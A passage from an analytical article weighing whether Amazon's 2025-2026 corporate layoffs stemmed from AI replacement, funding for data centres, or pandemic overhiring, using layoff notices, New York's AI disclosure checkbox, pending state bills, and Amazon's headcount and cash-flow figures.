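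Accounts of the closure differ on how official the leaderboard was. Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026) reported that an Amazon spokesperson described it as an informal tracker that a group of employees had built. But Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) cites an internal announcement that presented the dashboard and its badges as a project to raise awareness of what AI could do, and Amazon said the effort had achieved its goal of encouraging adoption.

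Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the company closed the leaderboard because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Some admitted cheating, and one did so after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. That account supports Plumb's description of the pressure and suggests that a low score could matter even if the leaderboard began as a side project.

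All this makes Amazon's usage figures a poor guide to how much work AI had taken over by January, because token counts include both real work and activity meant to please managers. If the people planning the layoffs relied on such figures, they could have overestimated how much work AI would soon be able to do. Cuts made in anticipation of AI could then have been a mistake even if nobody lied about the reason, although there is no direct evidence that the planners relied on these figures.

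Plumb's ranking calls for the same caution because it measured how much he used Kiro, not how much it helped. He may have used it both heavily and very effectively, and the reports of cheating date from months after he left.

In the October 2026 memo, Amazon's engineering leaders called the usage measures "deeply flawed" and warned that they could raise costs if managers turned them into targets. But they also wrote that the measures had correlated well with the output that mattered, partly because the teams that had embraced AI most were getting more done. AI may not account for all of that correlation, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner.

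### Complaints about the tools

Some employees were worried about AI before the January cuts. More than 1,000 have signed Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter*, which asks Jassy and his senior team for a more responsible rollout. KUOW's *Amazon cuts over 2,300 jobs in Washington* reported employees' warnings about AI in the week of the October round. The letter shows that unease was not limited to people who had lost their jobs, but not what most employees thought, because signing was voluntary and a thousand people would be about 0.3% of Amazon's corporate workforce.

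Amazon engineers also told The Guardian that they had to use AI, according to an opinion column reposted on longform.social. Their account matches what Plumb and the 404 Media employee said about pressure. The columnist concluded that Amazon was insisting on AI even where it didn't work well, but the columnist is a severe critic of the company's management, so that conclusion needs support from other sources.

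Some support came from a series of failures on Amazon's retail website in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week. At least one involved "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Amazon devoted its weekly retail technology meeting to finding out what was going wrong.

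Amazon denied that AI agents had caused its outages. According to the column on longform.social, its spokespeople blamed user error and said they had "no evidence" that AI tools made more mistakes than ordinary software development. They have a point, because a person can also follow an out-of-date wiki, and nobody outside Amazon can compare the error rates. It is also hard to tell whether the failures came from an AI agent's bad advice or from the loss of thousands of experienced colleagues a few weeks earlier. Still, the failures make it less plausible that by January AI could do the work of thousands of Amazon's engineers without close supervision.

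A Fortune reporter reached a similar view in November 2025, between the two rounds of cuts, writing that employees at Amazon and other technology companies had AI tools that promised higher productivity, but "human replacement has yet to materialize at scale". This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it is relevant because it was made after Amazon had probably settled the overall size of the layoffs.

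Complaints about unreliable tools are evidence against the claim that AI replaced workers, but not against the claim that Amazon cut jobs in anticipation of AI or to fund it, since neither requires a working tool. Pressing reluctant staff to use AI is roughly what a company making cuts in anticipation of AI would do, but a company that sells AI tools would also do it.

### Accounts of AI doing the work

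Most of the evidence that AI was doing large amounts of work at Amazon comes from management and dates from well after January. In August, *Amazon HR chief wrote 100,000 lines of code after cutting 30,000 jobs* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Beth Galetti, who had announced both rounds of layoffs, had produced 100,000 lines of code with AI. More than 1,500 employees joined her internal contest to build things within a few weeks. In November, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) described Velocity Labs, a team at Amazon Web Services that took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

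These are impressive examples, especially Galetti's, because heads of human resources don't usually write software. But lines of code are a bad measure of useful work, and Amazon's engineering leaders warned in October that counting them rewards complexity. It is also unclear whether anyone would have done this work without AI. If Amazon would otherwise have paid engineers to build Galetti's tools, AI saved labour, but if nobody would have built them, AI increased the company's output without making any existing job unnecessary.

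The dates matter even more because AI tools improved quickly during 2026. What an Amazon team could do in August or November is weak evidence of what it could do when managers were choosing which jobs to cut. Velocity Labs might show that Amazon was right to expect large savings in engineering time. That would make cuts made in anticipation of those savings look more reasonable in hindsight, but it would not show that AI was already doing the work of the people laid off.

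The reporting lacks a detailed account from someone whose job AI took over. The two senior employees who spoke to Nickelsburg came closest to describing this, but they said the colleagues had left before AI took on their work. Among laid-off employees, Plumb and Matt McClain, the forecaster who lost his job in October, have said the most about the reasons, and neither blamed AI. Plumb pointed to investors and visas, and McClain to the hiring surge. This is some evidence that replacement was uncommon, though reporters may just not have found the right people. Laid-off workers also can't see who or what does their work after they leave.

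## What the layoff notices filed with states show

The federal WARN Act requires companies with at least 100 employees to give the state 60 days' notice of layoffs affecting 50 or more people at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. In January, Amazon (2026) sent Virginia a notice listing five sites it was closing, roughly how many people worked at each, and the date the job losses would begin.

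New York has its own, stricter law, which applies to private businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). These businesses must give notice of a layoff if it affects 250 people, or 25 people who make up at least a third of the staff at a site. A company that cuts a few people at a time, or doesn't replace those who leave, may never have to file a notice.

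### The New York checkbox

New York also asks employers about AI. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul said she would make employers disclose in their notices whether a layoff was related to AI. She planned to do this by changing the state's regulations, according to Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. In March, the state added a checkbox to the form, a change that Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) called minimal. On the current form, employers can tick one or more of 17 reasons for a layoff. If they tick "technological innovation or automation", they must name the technology.

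WIRED reported on 9 February 2026 that no employer had ticked the automation box on New York's layoff notices. The state had received about 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* repeats these figures.

Employers may still not have ticked the AI box on any New York layoff notice. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) wrote on 3 December that no notice had cited AI "in the year since" New York added the box. Taken literally, that covers only the period until about March 2026, so an employer could have ticked it since then.

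### What Amazon told New York

Amazon was one of the 162 employers. WIRED found that it had listed 660 workers and given "economic" as the reason. Amazon told the state that it no longer needed people it had hired for the pandemic surge in online shopping.

This explanation applies to Amazon's October 2025 round of 14,000 layoffs, not the 16,000 announced on 28 January. The two are easy to confuse because some of the New York job losses took effect that same day, and WIRED published its findings less than two weeks later. But CoStar News' *These two Manhattan office buildings are set to bear the brunt* (2025) had already reported the same 660 jobs on 11 November as part of the October round. LayoffTracker's *Amazon* page lists a filing date of 28 October for one of the notices, which covers 56 people at 237 Park Avenue. The January date is when the 90 days' notice ran out.

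Amazon filed a separate New York notice for the January round, covering about 135 corporate employees at 1440 Broadway. Fox Business' *Hundreds of NYC roles reportedly included in Amazon's job reduction plan* relayed a report that Amazon had laid off more than 100 others in New York and that more filings would follow. WIRED's account of Amazon's reason doesn't cover these employees. The same reason may well apply to both rounds, since they look like parts of one plan, but that is an inference.

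Amazon filed at least one of the October notices on the day of Galetti's memo to staff. The stated reason, "economic", may still be consistent with Jassy's claim two days later that the cuts were "not really financially driven", because a profitable company can have more people than it needs. But Amazon emphasised overhiring to New York and how the company was organised to its employees.

Amazon was also expanding its New York offices at the time. CoStar News reported that in 2025 the company had bought a building on Fifth Avenue and signed one of Manhattan's largest office leases. Amazon had ordered its staff back to the office five days a week and had run out of room for them, so the property deals are poor evidence that it hadn't overhired.

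Amazon's filing goes further than its press statements. Its spokesperson's phrase "vast majority" left room for some cuts due to AI. If those made up 5% of the October round and Amazon had spread them evenly, they would account for 33 of the 660 layoffs in New York. Employers can tick several boxes, so Amazon could have ticked both "economic" and "technological innovation or automation". Perhaps the AI-related cuts were all in other states, or perhaps there were hardly any and "vast majority" was just cautious. Whoever filled in the form may also have given only the main reason.

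### How much an empty box proves

If these 162 companies filled in the form honestly and completely, technology played no part in the layoffs they reported, and it is probably a rare cause among similar employers too. If each employer had an independent 2% chance of reporting a layoff to which technology had contributed, the chance that none of the 162 would do so is about 4%. If each had a 1% chance, it is about 20%.

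Technology very likely played some part in the layoffs. The box covers automation of every kind, including machinery and ordinary software, and companies have long cut jobs because of those. Employers across the country also publicly named AI as a reason for 54,694 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures that Giella cites. Few of those cuts may have been in New York, but the count of zero still seems more likely to come from faulty reporting than from a true absence of such layoffs.

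One likely fault in the question about AI is that New York never amended its WARN statute to include it, as the National Law Review points out. Employers therefore have less reason to worry about their answer than about, say, the date of a layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox would mean little until it was clear what counted as an AI-related layoff and whether employers had to disclose one.

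The penalties are also weak. New York can fine an employer up to $500 a day, and workers can claim back pay, but both mainly apply when a company gives too little notice. An employer that gives the full 90 days but leaves out one of its reasons risks very little. "Economic" is such a broad reason that it would rarely be false anyway.

Companies do sometimes admit AI's role in a legal document. Oracle, a business software company, stated in its June 2026 annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission that adopting AI "has resulted" in workforce reductions, as National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports. Oracle's headcount had fallen by about 21,000 in a year, though the company did not say how much of that was due to AI. A company that misleads its investors can face expensive lawsuits, and investors may welcome news of AI savings, but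 neither incentive applies to a form filed with the state labour department.

A filing is probably somewhat more reliable than a press statement, since lawyers often check it and workers can sue over a defective notice.

Amazon's answer is therefore some evidence against replacement by AI as the main cause of the October cuts, but much weaker evidence against the other ways AI can lead to layoffs. A manager who cut a job because she expected an AI tool to do the work next year might see no reason to tick a box about automation. If Amazon cut jobs to pay for data centres, "economic" would be an accurate answer.

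### Engineers, managers and recruiters

Some states collect lists of job titles, so the notices help show which jobs Amazon cut. CNBC reported in November 2025 that Amazon's October filings in Washington, California, New York and New Jersey covered more than 4,700 jobs, nearly 40% of them in engineering. In Washington, GeekWire counted more than 600 software development engineers among about 2,300 people, or roughly a quarter.

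These figures leave out about two-thirds of the October round, including everyone who worked outside the US. The January filings are also incomplete. Layoff Alert, a website that collects state notices, lists 2,198 layoffs in Washington, 240 in New Jersey and 135 in New York City, not counting closures. Together they make up about 16% of the 16,000 January layoffs.

Amazon may have cut many managers, but the October figures suggest that thinning management doesn't fully explain the layoffs. If nearly 40% of the jobs were in engineering, managers held at most a little over 60% of them, unless many of the engineers were also managers. The real share was probably far lower, since the rest included many other kinds of specialists.

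If AI were replacing workers, one would expect software engineers to lose their jobs, because writing code is one of the things AI does best. But Amazon employs so many engineers that almost any large layoff there would include them, so the question is whether they were more likely to be laid off than their colleagues. Their 40% share of the cuts would mean they faced twice the risk everyone else did if they made up a quarter of the corporate workforce in those four states, but the same risk if they made up 40% of it. Amazon doesn't publish the workforce breakdown needed to make this comparison.

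Even if engineers were more likely than other employees to lose their jobs, the cause might not be AI. Amazon may have hired too many engineers during the pandemic, or it may have stopped work on the products they were building. Some of the October cuts in California were at its video game studios, where the company was halting much of its work on big-budget online games. A company that abandons a game no longer needs the programmers, artists or producers who were making it, whether or not AI could do their work.

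The recruiter layoffs in the notices are just as ambiguous, because they could reflect overhiring or replacement by AI. In October, Amazon was reportedly planning deep cuts in human resources, and a company that has stopped growing needs fewer recruiters. But Giella describes employers using AI agents to score and reject job applications before anyone reads them, which used to be recruiters' work.

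The notices list job titles and office addresses but not teams, which makes it hard to tell whether jobs were cut because projects closed or because AI replaced workers. Closing projects should remove nearly everyone on a few teams, whatever their occupation, while replacement should remove some of the people doing similar work on many teams that continue. Overall, the mix of jobs seems most consistent with several causes at once, and it fits the overhiring that Amazon described to New York at least as well as the excess layers it described to its staff.

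### Attempts to get better answers

New York legislators have proposed two ways to improve on the checkbox. The New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence workforce impact transparency act* (2026), a bill by Senator Jeremy Cooney, would add the AI question to the WARN statute. Employers would have to state whether a layoff was due "in whole or in part" to AI or automation, estimate the percentage of positions affected and briefly describe the technology. They would have to give those details only as far as they knew them when they filed.

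The other proposal, the AI Labor Information Act, would have companies report annually instead of answering a question about a single layoff. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require publicly traded companies doing business in the state, and any other business with more than 50 employees, to estimate how many people AI had displaced, how many they had hired because of AI, and how many vacant positions they had left unfilled because of it. The last estimate could be especially useful for Amazon, because its workforce could shrink as Jassy forecast without any layoffs to report.

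Both houses of New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026. Governor Hochul had not signed it by early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026), and she has until the end of the year to decide. If she signs it, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027.

Other states have moved faster, and Congress has a bill of its own.

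| Measure | What employers must or would have to report | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Cooney bill (S8928) | AI's role in each layoff that requires a WARN notice | In the Senate Labor Committee since January 2026 |
| New York, AI Labor Information Act (S8706B) | Yearly estimates of jobs lost, gained and left unfilled because of AI | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in early September |
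| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs in a WARN notice are connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California, SB 951 | Whether AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
| Federal, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, to the Department of Labor | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026, not passed |

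California's law will have a statutory basis, which New York's checkbox lacks. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves existing penalties unchanged, so employers may still see little risk in answering vaguely.

The AI Labor Information Act has a similar weakness. It would fine employers up to $500 a day for failing to report, and would give them 90 days to correct the failure. A year of maximum fines would total $182,500, less than Amazon's operating income for an average minute and a half in the third quarter of 2025. The state would publish totals by industry, region and size of business, so the public might never see Amazon's own estimate.

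Erica Groshen, a former commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, has a more basic objection. She opposes asking employers about causes at all. The director of the imaginary team of ten could defend attributing one, two or all four of her cuts to AI, depending on whether she counted cuts based on forecasts and cuts made to fund AI. If thousands of employers made that choice in different ways, nobody could interpret the total.

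Critics of the AI Labor Information Act have made similar arguments. David Kertai, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told the National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive without directly replacing them, so AI's part in a layoff is usually unclear. Senator George Borrello asked during the floor debate how anyone would know that AI was the cause, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026).

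Supporters reply that legislators need some data before they can respond sensibly. In the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Michelle Hinchey, argued that the state should collect figures every year. This is reasonable, because even biased estimates can reveal a trend if the bias stays about the same. But the bias might change, because Hinchey's original bill would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI, and employers who think such a tax might return have a reason to keep their estimates low.

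It would probably be better to ask employers for things they can count, such as how many people they employ in each occupation and which AI tools those people use. Researchers could then compare similar companies that adopted AI at different times. The AI Labor Information Act would collect some information about AI use, but not headcount by occupation.

Neither New York bill would have done much to reveal cuts made to fund AI. Cooney's bill covers technology that has "replaced or materially altered" the duties of the people affected, and Hinchey's covers jobs lost to the "use" of AI. If Amazon laid off an engineer to help pay for a data centre, it could truthfully leave that engineer out of the reports required by either bill.

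## What Amazon's hiring and spending figures show

Amazon's accounts are better evidence of whether it cut jobs to fund AI, because they show how much it was investing and how much cash it had left. Its headcount figures help test the overhiring explanation it gave New York.

### Most of the pandemic hires worked in warehouses

Amazon's headcount, which excludes contractors and temporary workers, doubled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. Mortensen (2024) compiled the year-end figures up to 2023, and the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the results Amazon (2026) published on 5 February.

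| End of year | Employees | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 798,000 | |
| 2020 | 1,298,000 | +500,000 |
| 2021 | 1,608,000 | +310,000 |
| 2022 | 1,541,000 | −67,000 |
| 2023 | 1,525,000 | −16,000 |
| 2024 | 1,556,000 | +31,000 |
| 2025 | 1,576,000 | +20,000 |

The doubling is weak evidence about corporate jobs because much of it came from warehouse hiring. Amazon said in its 2020 annual report that it had added more than 400,000 workers since February of that year to expand its warehouses, according to GeekWire. Bloomberg found a similar pattern in Amazon's filings with the US government. The company employed about 379,000 more people in the US in October 2020 than a year earlier, and minority workers in the category "laborers and helpers" made up 61% of the increase. With white workers included, the category accounted for about four in five new hires, according to *Amazon diversity data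 shows divide remains between corporate, warehouse workers* (2021).

Amazon doesn't seem to have published a corporate headcount from before the pandemic, so outsiders can't say how fast its corporate workforce grew. But if four in five of the 810,000 people it added in 2020 and 2021 were labourers, about 160,000 were not. Some of those ran warehouse shifts or served customers in shops, so Amazon probably added well under 160,000 corporate employees.

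Overhiring can explain all 57,000 corporate layoffs since Jassy took over only if more than a third of the office hiring in those two years was excessive. That share is high, but not absurd for a company growing so fast. By comparison, Amazon's total headcount fell by only 83,000 over the next two years, about a tenth of what it had added, so it seems to have found work for most of its new warehouse staff.

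The total is also nearly useless for tracking the corporate cuts. Amazon's *Employer Information Report (EEO-1 Component 1)* lists 1,192,263 US employees in October 2024, of whom about 61% were labourers and helpers and 21% were executives, managers and professionals. Between September and December 2025, the worldwide total fell by 2,000, even though Amazon had announced 14,000 layoffs. Many of the people laid off were still on the payroll during their notice period, and ordinary warehouse hiring can easily hide a change of that size.

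### Why an excess from 2022 would last until 2025

The timing is a bigger problem for the overhiring explanation. Amazon had already announced 27,000 job cuts by early 2023, and its sales then grew by 11% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Growth like that would normally create work for some of a company's excess employees.

Amazon could also have cut jobs without layoffs by not replacing employees who quit. The first wave of layoffs would have left about 323,000 of its roughly 350,000 corporate employees. If only 5% of them quit each year, Amazon could have eliminated more than 30,000 jobs this way in two years. The company even encourages some departures. *Amazon is planning a new wave of layoffs, sources say* (Del Rey, 2025) reports that executives regularly give managers a target for "unregretted attrition", the percentage of employees Amazon would be content to lose.

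If Amazon still had 30,000 too many employees in October 2025, either it had kept hiring or its excess was of a kind that attrition doesn't remove.

Some evidence suggests that Amazon kept hiring. *Amazon's layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025) put the 14,000 October cuts at about 4% of the corporate workforce. That implies about 350,000 corporate employees, the same number as before most of the earlier layoffs. Taken literally, this means Amazon had refilled all 27,000 jobs it had cut earlier. But 14,000 is also about 4% of 323,000, roughly the headcount if it had refilled none of them, and the percentage may be based on the old headcount. Amazon's new H-1B approvals rose in fiscal 2025, which is slightly better evidence that it was still recruiting for office jobs, though the rise doesn't show how much the workforce grew.

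If Amazon did refill those jobs, the pandemic doesn't fully explain the later cuts. Either Amazon hired too many people again, or it later decided it needed fewer. AI could be one reason for that decision.

Persistent layers of management explain the delay better. Jassy has blamed them on pandemic overhiring, as Nickelsburg reported, which connects the reason Amazon gave New York with the one it gave its staff. Higher sales may give a surplus analyst useful work, but they don't make an unnecessary round of approval more useful. Attrition also does little to remove layers, because when a middle manager quits, the team still needs someone to report to, and the company usually fills the post unless it redesigns the whole chain.

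But removing management layers probably doesn't account for all 30,000 job cuts. Amazon's government filing lists about 88,000 managers and executives in the US in October 2024, including those in warehouses. If managers make up the same share of staff in other countries, Amazon had about 114,000 worldwide, many of them in warehouse jobs that these layoffs didn't affect. Even if all of them are counted, meeting Jassy's 15% target would remove only about 15,000 managers, half of the 30,000. This is a rough estimate, because Amazon warns that the government's job categories differ from its own.

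The overhiring explanation fits the cuts to recruiters best. McClain, the laid-off workforce planner, told Nickelsburg that demand for recruiters drops "so drastically" when a company stops growing quickly. But Del Rey put Amazon's entire human resources division at more than 10,000 people. Cutting 15% of it would remove more than 1,500 jobs, or about 5% of the 30,000 cut.

Laura Ullrich, an economist at the jobs site Indeed, told The Wall Street Journal in January that layoffs at big companies were "still about" the post-pandemic hiring boom, according to a summary by the trade group NACS (2026). She may well be right about large employers in general. At Amazon, overhiring during the boom probably explains part of the cuts, but it doesn't explain why they came three years later unless extra layers of management persisted or the company hired more people after the boom.

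### Rising profits and disappearing cash

Amazon's profits were growing when it made the cuts, but its free cash flow had fallen sharply. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $638.0bn | $716.9bn | +12% |
| Operating income | $68.6bn | $80.0bn | +17% |
| Cash from operations | $115.9bn | $139.5bn | +20% |
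| Capital spending | $77.7bn | $128.3bn | +65% |
| Free cash flow | $38.2bn | $11.2bn | −71% |

Amazon attributed the rise in capital spending mainly to AI. The total covers warehouses, robots and satellites as well as data centres.

Amazon's spending plans kept growing. In 2025 it first said it would spend more than $100 billion that year. By the end of October its forecast was about $125 billion, and it expected to spend more in 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. On 5 February 2026, eight days after announcing the January layoffs, it forecast about $200 billion for the year, so executives must have been working on the two plans at about the same time. Jassy raised the forecast to $220 billion in July and kept it there in October, D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

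| Results published | Free cash flow, previous 12 months | Capital spending forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $14.8bn | About $125bn for 2025 |
| February 2026 | $11.2bn | About $200bn for 2026 |
| April 2026 | $1.2bn | About $200bn for 2026 |
| July 2026 | −$7.6bn | $220bn for 2026 |
| October 2026 | −$42.4bn | $220bn for 2026 |

A year after the first round of cuts, Amazon was spending far more cash than its operations brought in. Yet Amazon (2026) reported an operating margin of 13.9% for the third quarter of 2026, its highest on record. Both can be true because a company deducts the cost of a data centre from its profits over the years it uses the building and the chips, rather than all at once when it pays. This expense is called depreciation.

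### What 30,000 salaries would buy

There seems to be no published estimate of what Amazon saved by cutting these jobs, so this calculation assumes that an average corporate job costs the company $250,000 a year, including salary, shares, benefits, payroll taxes and office space. Amazon raised the maximum base pay for corporate employees to $350,000 in 2022, according to S&P Global (2022), and many employees also receive a lot of stock. But most employees earn well below the maximum, and some of those laid off worked in countries with lower salaries.

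At $250,000 each, 30,000 jobs cost $7.5 billion a year. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumption.

| Assumed cost per job | Annual saving | Share of 2025 capital spending | Share of the $200bn forecast | Share of 2025 free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $4.5bn | 3.5% | 2.3% | 40% |
| $250,000 | $7.5bn | 5.8% | 3.8% | 67% |
| $400,000 | $12.0bn | 9.4% | 6.0% | 107% |

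Even the highest savings estimate is less than a tenth of one year's capital spending. On the middle assumption, a full year's savings would have paid for about three weeks of capital spending in 2025. The $20 billion that Jassy added to the 2026 forecast in July is more than two and a half times what the layoffs would save in a year. So the claim that the cuts paid for the data centres is wrong if it means they supplied most, or even a large part, of the money.

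The layoffs didn't free up money for other spending in 2025, and they made Amazon's finances slightly worse in the short run. Because of the 90-day notice period, many employees cut in October would have stayed on the payroll for the rest of the year. Amazon also recorded $2.7 billion in severance costs in 2025, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026).

The savings look much larger next to free cash flow. On the middle assumption, they equal two-thirds of the 2025 total, mostly because so little cash was left that year. The ratio became meaningless in 2026, when free cash flow turned negative. The two-thirds figure is also too high, because Amazon pays its staff partly in shares, which don't use cash. If shares made up a third of the $250,000, the cash saving would be $5 billion, or 45% of 2025 free cash flow.

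However, payroll is one of the few costs managers can cut quickly. Most of Amazon's $637 billion of operating expenses in 2025 went on things like goods, shipping and warehouses, which it can't cut much without selling less or delivering more slowly. Depreciation is the cost of equipment it has already bought. An executive who wants to save several billion dollars within a year without giving up any AI chips has few other options. Severance for the two rounds came to about $2.5 billion, counting the charges for the second half of 2025, so the savings would cover it in about four months.

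The cuts also look more useful if the aim was to protect profits. Amazon's depreciation and amortisation, which includes some costs unrelated to data centres, rose by $13.0 billion in 2025. A saving of $7.5 billion would offset more than half of an increase that size. Healthy profit margins might reassure investors who are nervous about AI spending, even as the cash runs out. The most plausible version of the claim that Amazon cut jobs to fund AI seems to be that the layoffs could have helped to offset the data centres' effect on profits, though they did little to pay for the data centres themselves.

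Amazon also had other sources of money. It held $123.0 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025. In the last three months of that year, between the two rounds of layoffs, it raised $14.9 billion in long-term debt, about twice the assumed annual saving from the job cuts. But Amazon has to repay that debt, and the saving would recur every year the jobs stayed cut. Cutting the 30,000 jobs would save $37.5 billion over five years.

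Events after the layoffs are some evidence against a cash shortage as the main cause. Free cash flow fell by more than $50 billion between the February and October 2026 results, yet Amazon has not announced another round of layoffs on the scale of the first two. If Amazon cut jobs whenever cash ran short, a much bigger round would have been likely in 2026. It may have had fewer jobs left that it could cut without harming the business, but it was clearly willing to let free cash flow turn negative.

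### Jassy's denial and the accounts

In October 2025, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not really financially driven". The same day, Amazon reported that its free cash flow over the previous 12 months had fallen 69% to $14.8 billion, from $47.7 billion a year earlier. Amazon's annual report describes the company's financial focus as long-term growth in free cash flow.

Several outsiders thought money was a motive. Two weeks before the October announcement, Del Rey wrote that the planned layoffs came as Amazon looked for ways to lower employee costs while investing aggressively in AI. The experts Nickelsburg cited went further, seeing the layoffs as a way to free up capital for data centres. But the layoffs freed little capital compared with what Amazon was spending, so the figures better fit Andy Challenger's more cautious point about pressure.

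Jassy was right if he meant that Amazon could afford to keep the 14,000 people. Amazon's operating income for that quarter was the same as a year earlier, even after it deducted $2.5 billion to settle a Federal Trade Commission lawsuit and $1.8 billion for severance. Without those two charges, operating income would have risen by about 25%.

His distinction between culture and money is less convincing. Amazon wrote in its annual report that it tries to "maintain a lean culture" to limit unnecessary growth in fixed costs. The sentence reads like standard wording and isn't directly about the layoffs. But if a lean culture is partly a way to control costs, a cut can be about both.

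In the same report, Amazon said it expected its spending on technology and infrastructure to rise as it added "infrastructure and employees", including for its AI projects. It published the report in early February, soon after telling 16,000 people that it was cutting their jobs. This may also be standard wording, but it fits Galetti's October promise to shift resources to the company's biggest bets. If Amazon was replacing some kinds of employees with others, the net saving on payroll would be smaller than $7.5 billion, and part of the money would have gone to AI staff.

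Amazon's severance charges may indicate when it decided on the cuts. It recorded $1.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2025 and $730 million in the following quarter. If the first charge covered only the October round, it came to about $129,000 per person, while the second would be only about $46,000 for each of the 16,000 people cut in January. Perhaps the January group was cheaper to dismiss, or Amazon recorded some of their severance in 2026. But it seems at least as likely that the first charge included part of the January round. That would support the view that both rounds were part of one plan, which Amazon had largely settled by the autumn.

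If so, the $200 billion forecast probably didn't determine the size of the cuts, unless executives already had a similar figure in mind. In October, investors knew only that spending would rise in 2026. But free cash flow had already fallen sharply by then, so financial pressure could still have influenced the plan.

Amazon's accounts can show that it was under pressure to save money and could do so by cutting jobs, but not why its executives chose to. If Jassy had flattened the company purely to speed up decisions, payroll would have fallen by the same amount, and the savings would have gone into the same pool of cash that pays for data centres. The accounts also can't rule out a motive that McClain suggested to Nickelsburg, which was that the cuts were "a forcing mechanism" and Amazon expected people to become more efficient by using AI. A manager with that aim might cut a team before AI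 could do its work, to make the remaining staff find ways to use it.

Internal budget documents could help settle the question. If Amazon's finance department gave each division a target for payroll savings while drawing up the capital budget, that would be strong evidence that the company cut jobs to fund AI. The reported plan to cut up to 15% of human resources staff suggests that at least one division had a target, but it doesn't show who set the target or what the savings were for.

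## The arguments economists and analysts made

Economists and analysts could not see Amazon's internal plans either. Those who doubted in January and February 2026 that AI was behind big layoffs argued from general facts about how companies adopt technology and what executives gain by talking about it. Two of the best-known arguments came out before Amazon's announcement on 28 January. They were aimed at employers that had blamed AI for their cuts, which Amazon mostly denied doing, so they may not apply to Amazon.

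### Time saved by employees but not by the company

Karan Girotra, a management professor at Cornell University, was one of the few who discussed Amazon by name. When the Associated Press asked him about AI's role, he said, "We just don't know," according to its report in Carrier Management. He argued that most of AI's time savings go to individual employees, who finish their work earlier, and that a company needs time to adjust its management structure before it can run with fewer people. He was not convinced that Amazon had done so, and said it was still scaling back from its pandemic hiring.

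If AI saves each of ten analysts half a day a week, together they save five days, which is one full-time job. But every analyst still has nine-tenths of their own work to do. To cut a job, their manager has to divide one analyst's work among the other nine, who must first learn it. Until that happens, the company still pays ten salaries, and each analyst has half a day free each week.

The delay should be much shorter where employees do interchangeable work. If 1,000 support agents answer calls from a shared queue and AI saves each of them 10% of their time, the company needs about 100 fewer agents almost at once. Salesforce attributed 4,000 support job cuts to AI. HCAMag's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports that Fabian Stephany of the Oxford Internet Institute, who is otherwise wary of AI explanations, found that plausible. But many of the jobs Amazon cut in October were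 in engineering. Girotra's argument is fairly strong there, because people look after different systems and can't easily take over each other's work.

Girotra's argument is weaker in Amazon's case because Jassy had been removing management layers since before the October round, so some of the adjustment Girotra had in mind may already have been under way. Girotra acknowledged that AI might be leading companies to cut middle managers, but he thought the people making layoff decisions "just need to cut costs" and did not care much about the reason.

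A company can also cut jobs first and reorganise afterwards, as the laid-off workforce planner Matt McClain suspected Amazon was doing. Girotra's argument explains why AI had probably not made thousands of Amazon jobs unnecessary by January, but managers could still have cut those jobs to make the remaining staff find ways of using AI.

Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale University, made a broader version of the same argument to The Guardian, which HCAMag summarises. She said that ChatGPT was only three years old and that workforces do not adjust to a new technology immediately. This is a good generalisation from past technologies, though a company can give its staff a chatbot much faster than a factory could install new machines. Gimbel also told Rogelberg that economic pressure can speed up the adjustment. Trade restrictions during the Napoleonic Wars led British mill owners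 to rush to buy power looms. Amazon was also under pressure, from its spending on data centres, so it may have adjusted faster than usual.

### Missing productivity growth

Oxford Economics, an economic forecasting firm, published the briefing *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) on 7 January. It proposed a test for the whole economy. If AI is doing the work of many people who have left, output per worker should be growing faster than before, because fewer workers are producing the same output. Generally it wasn't, and the firm concluded that companies did not seem to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. It even found that productivity growth had slowed recently, according to Lichtenberg's *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (2026).

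A small example shows what the test can detect. An economy has 1,000 workers who produce $100,000 of goods and services an hour, or $100 each on average. Employers then lay off 20 of them.

| What happens | Output an hour | People working | Output per worker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work of the 20, who find no other job | $100,000 | 980 | $102.04 | +2% |
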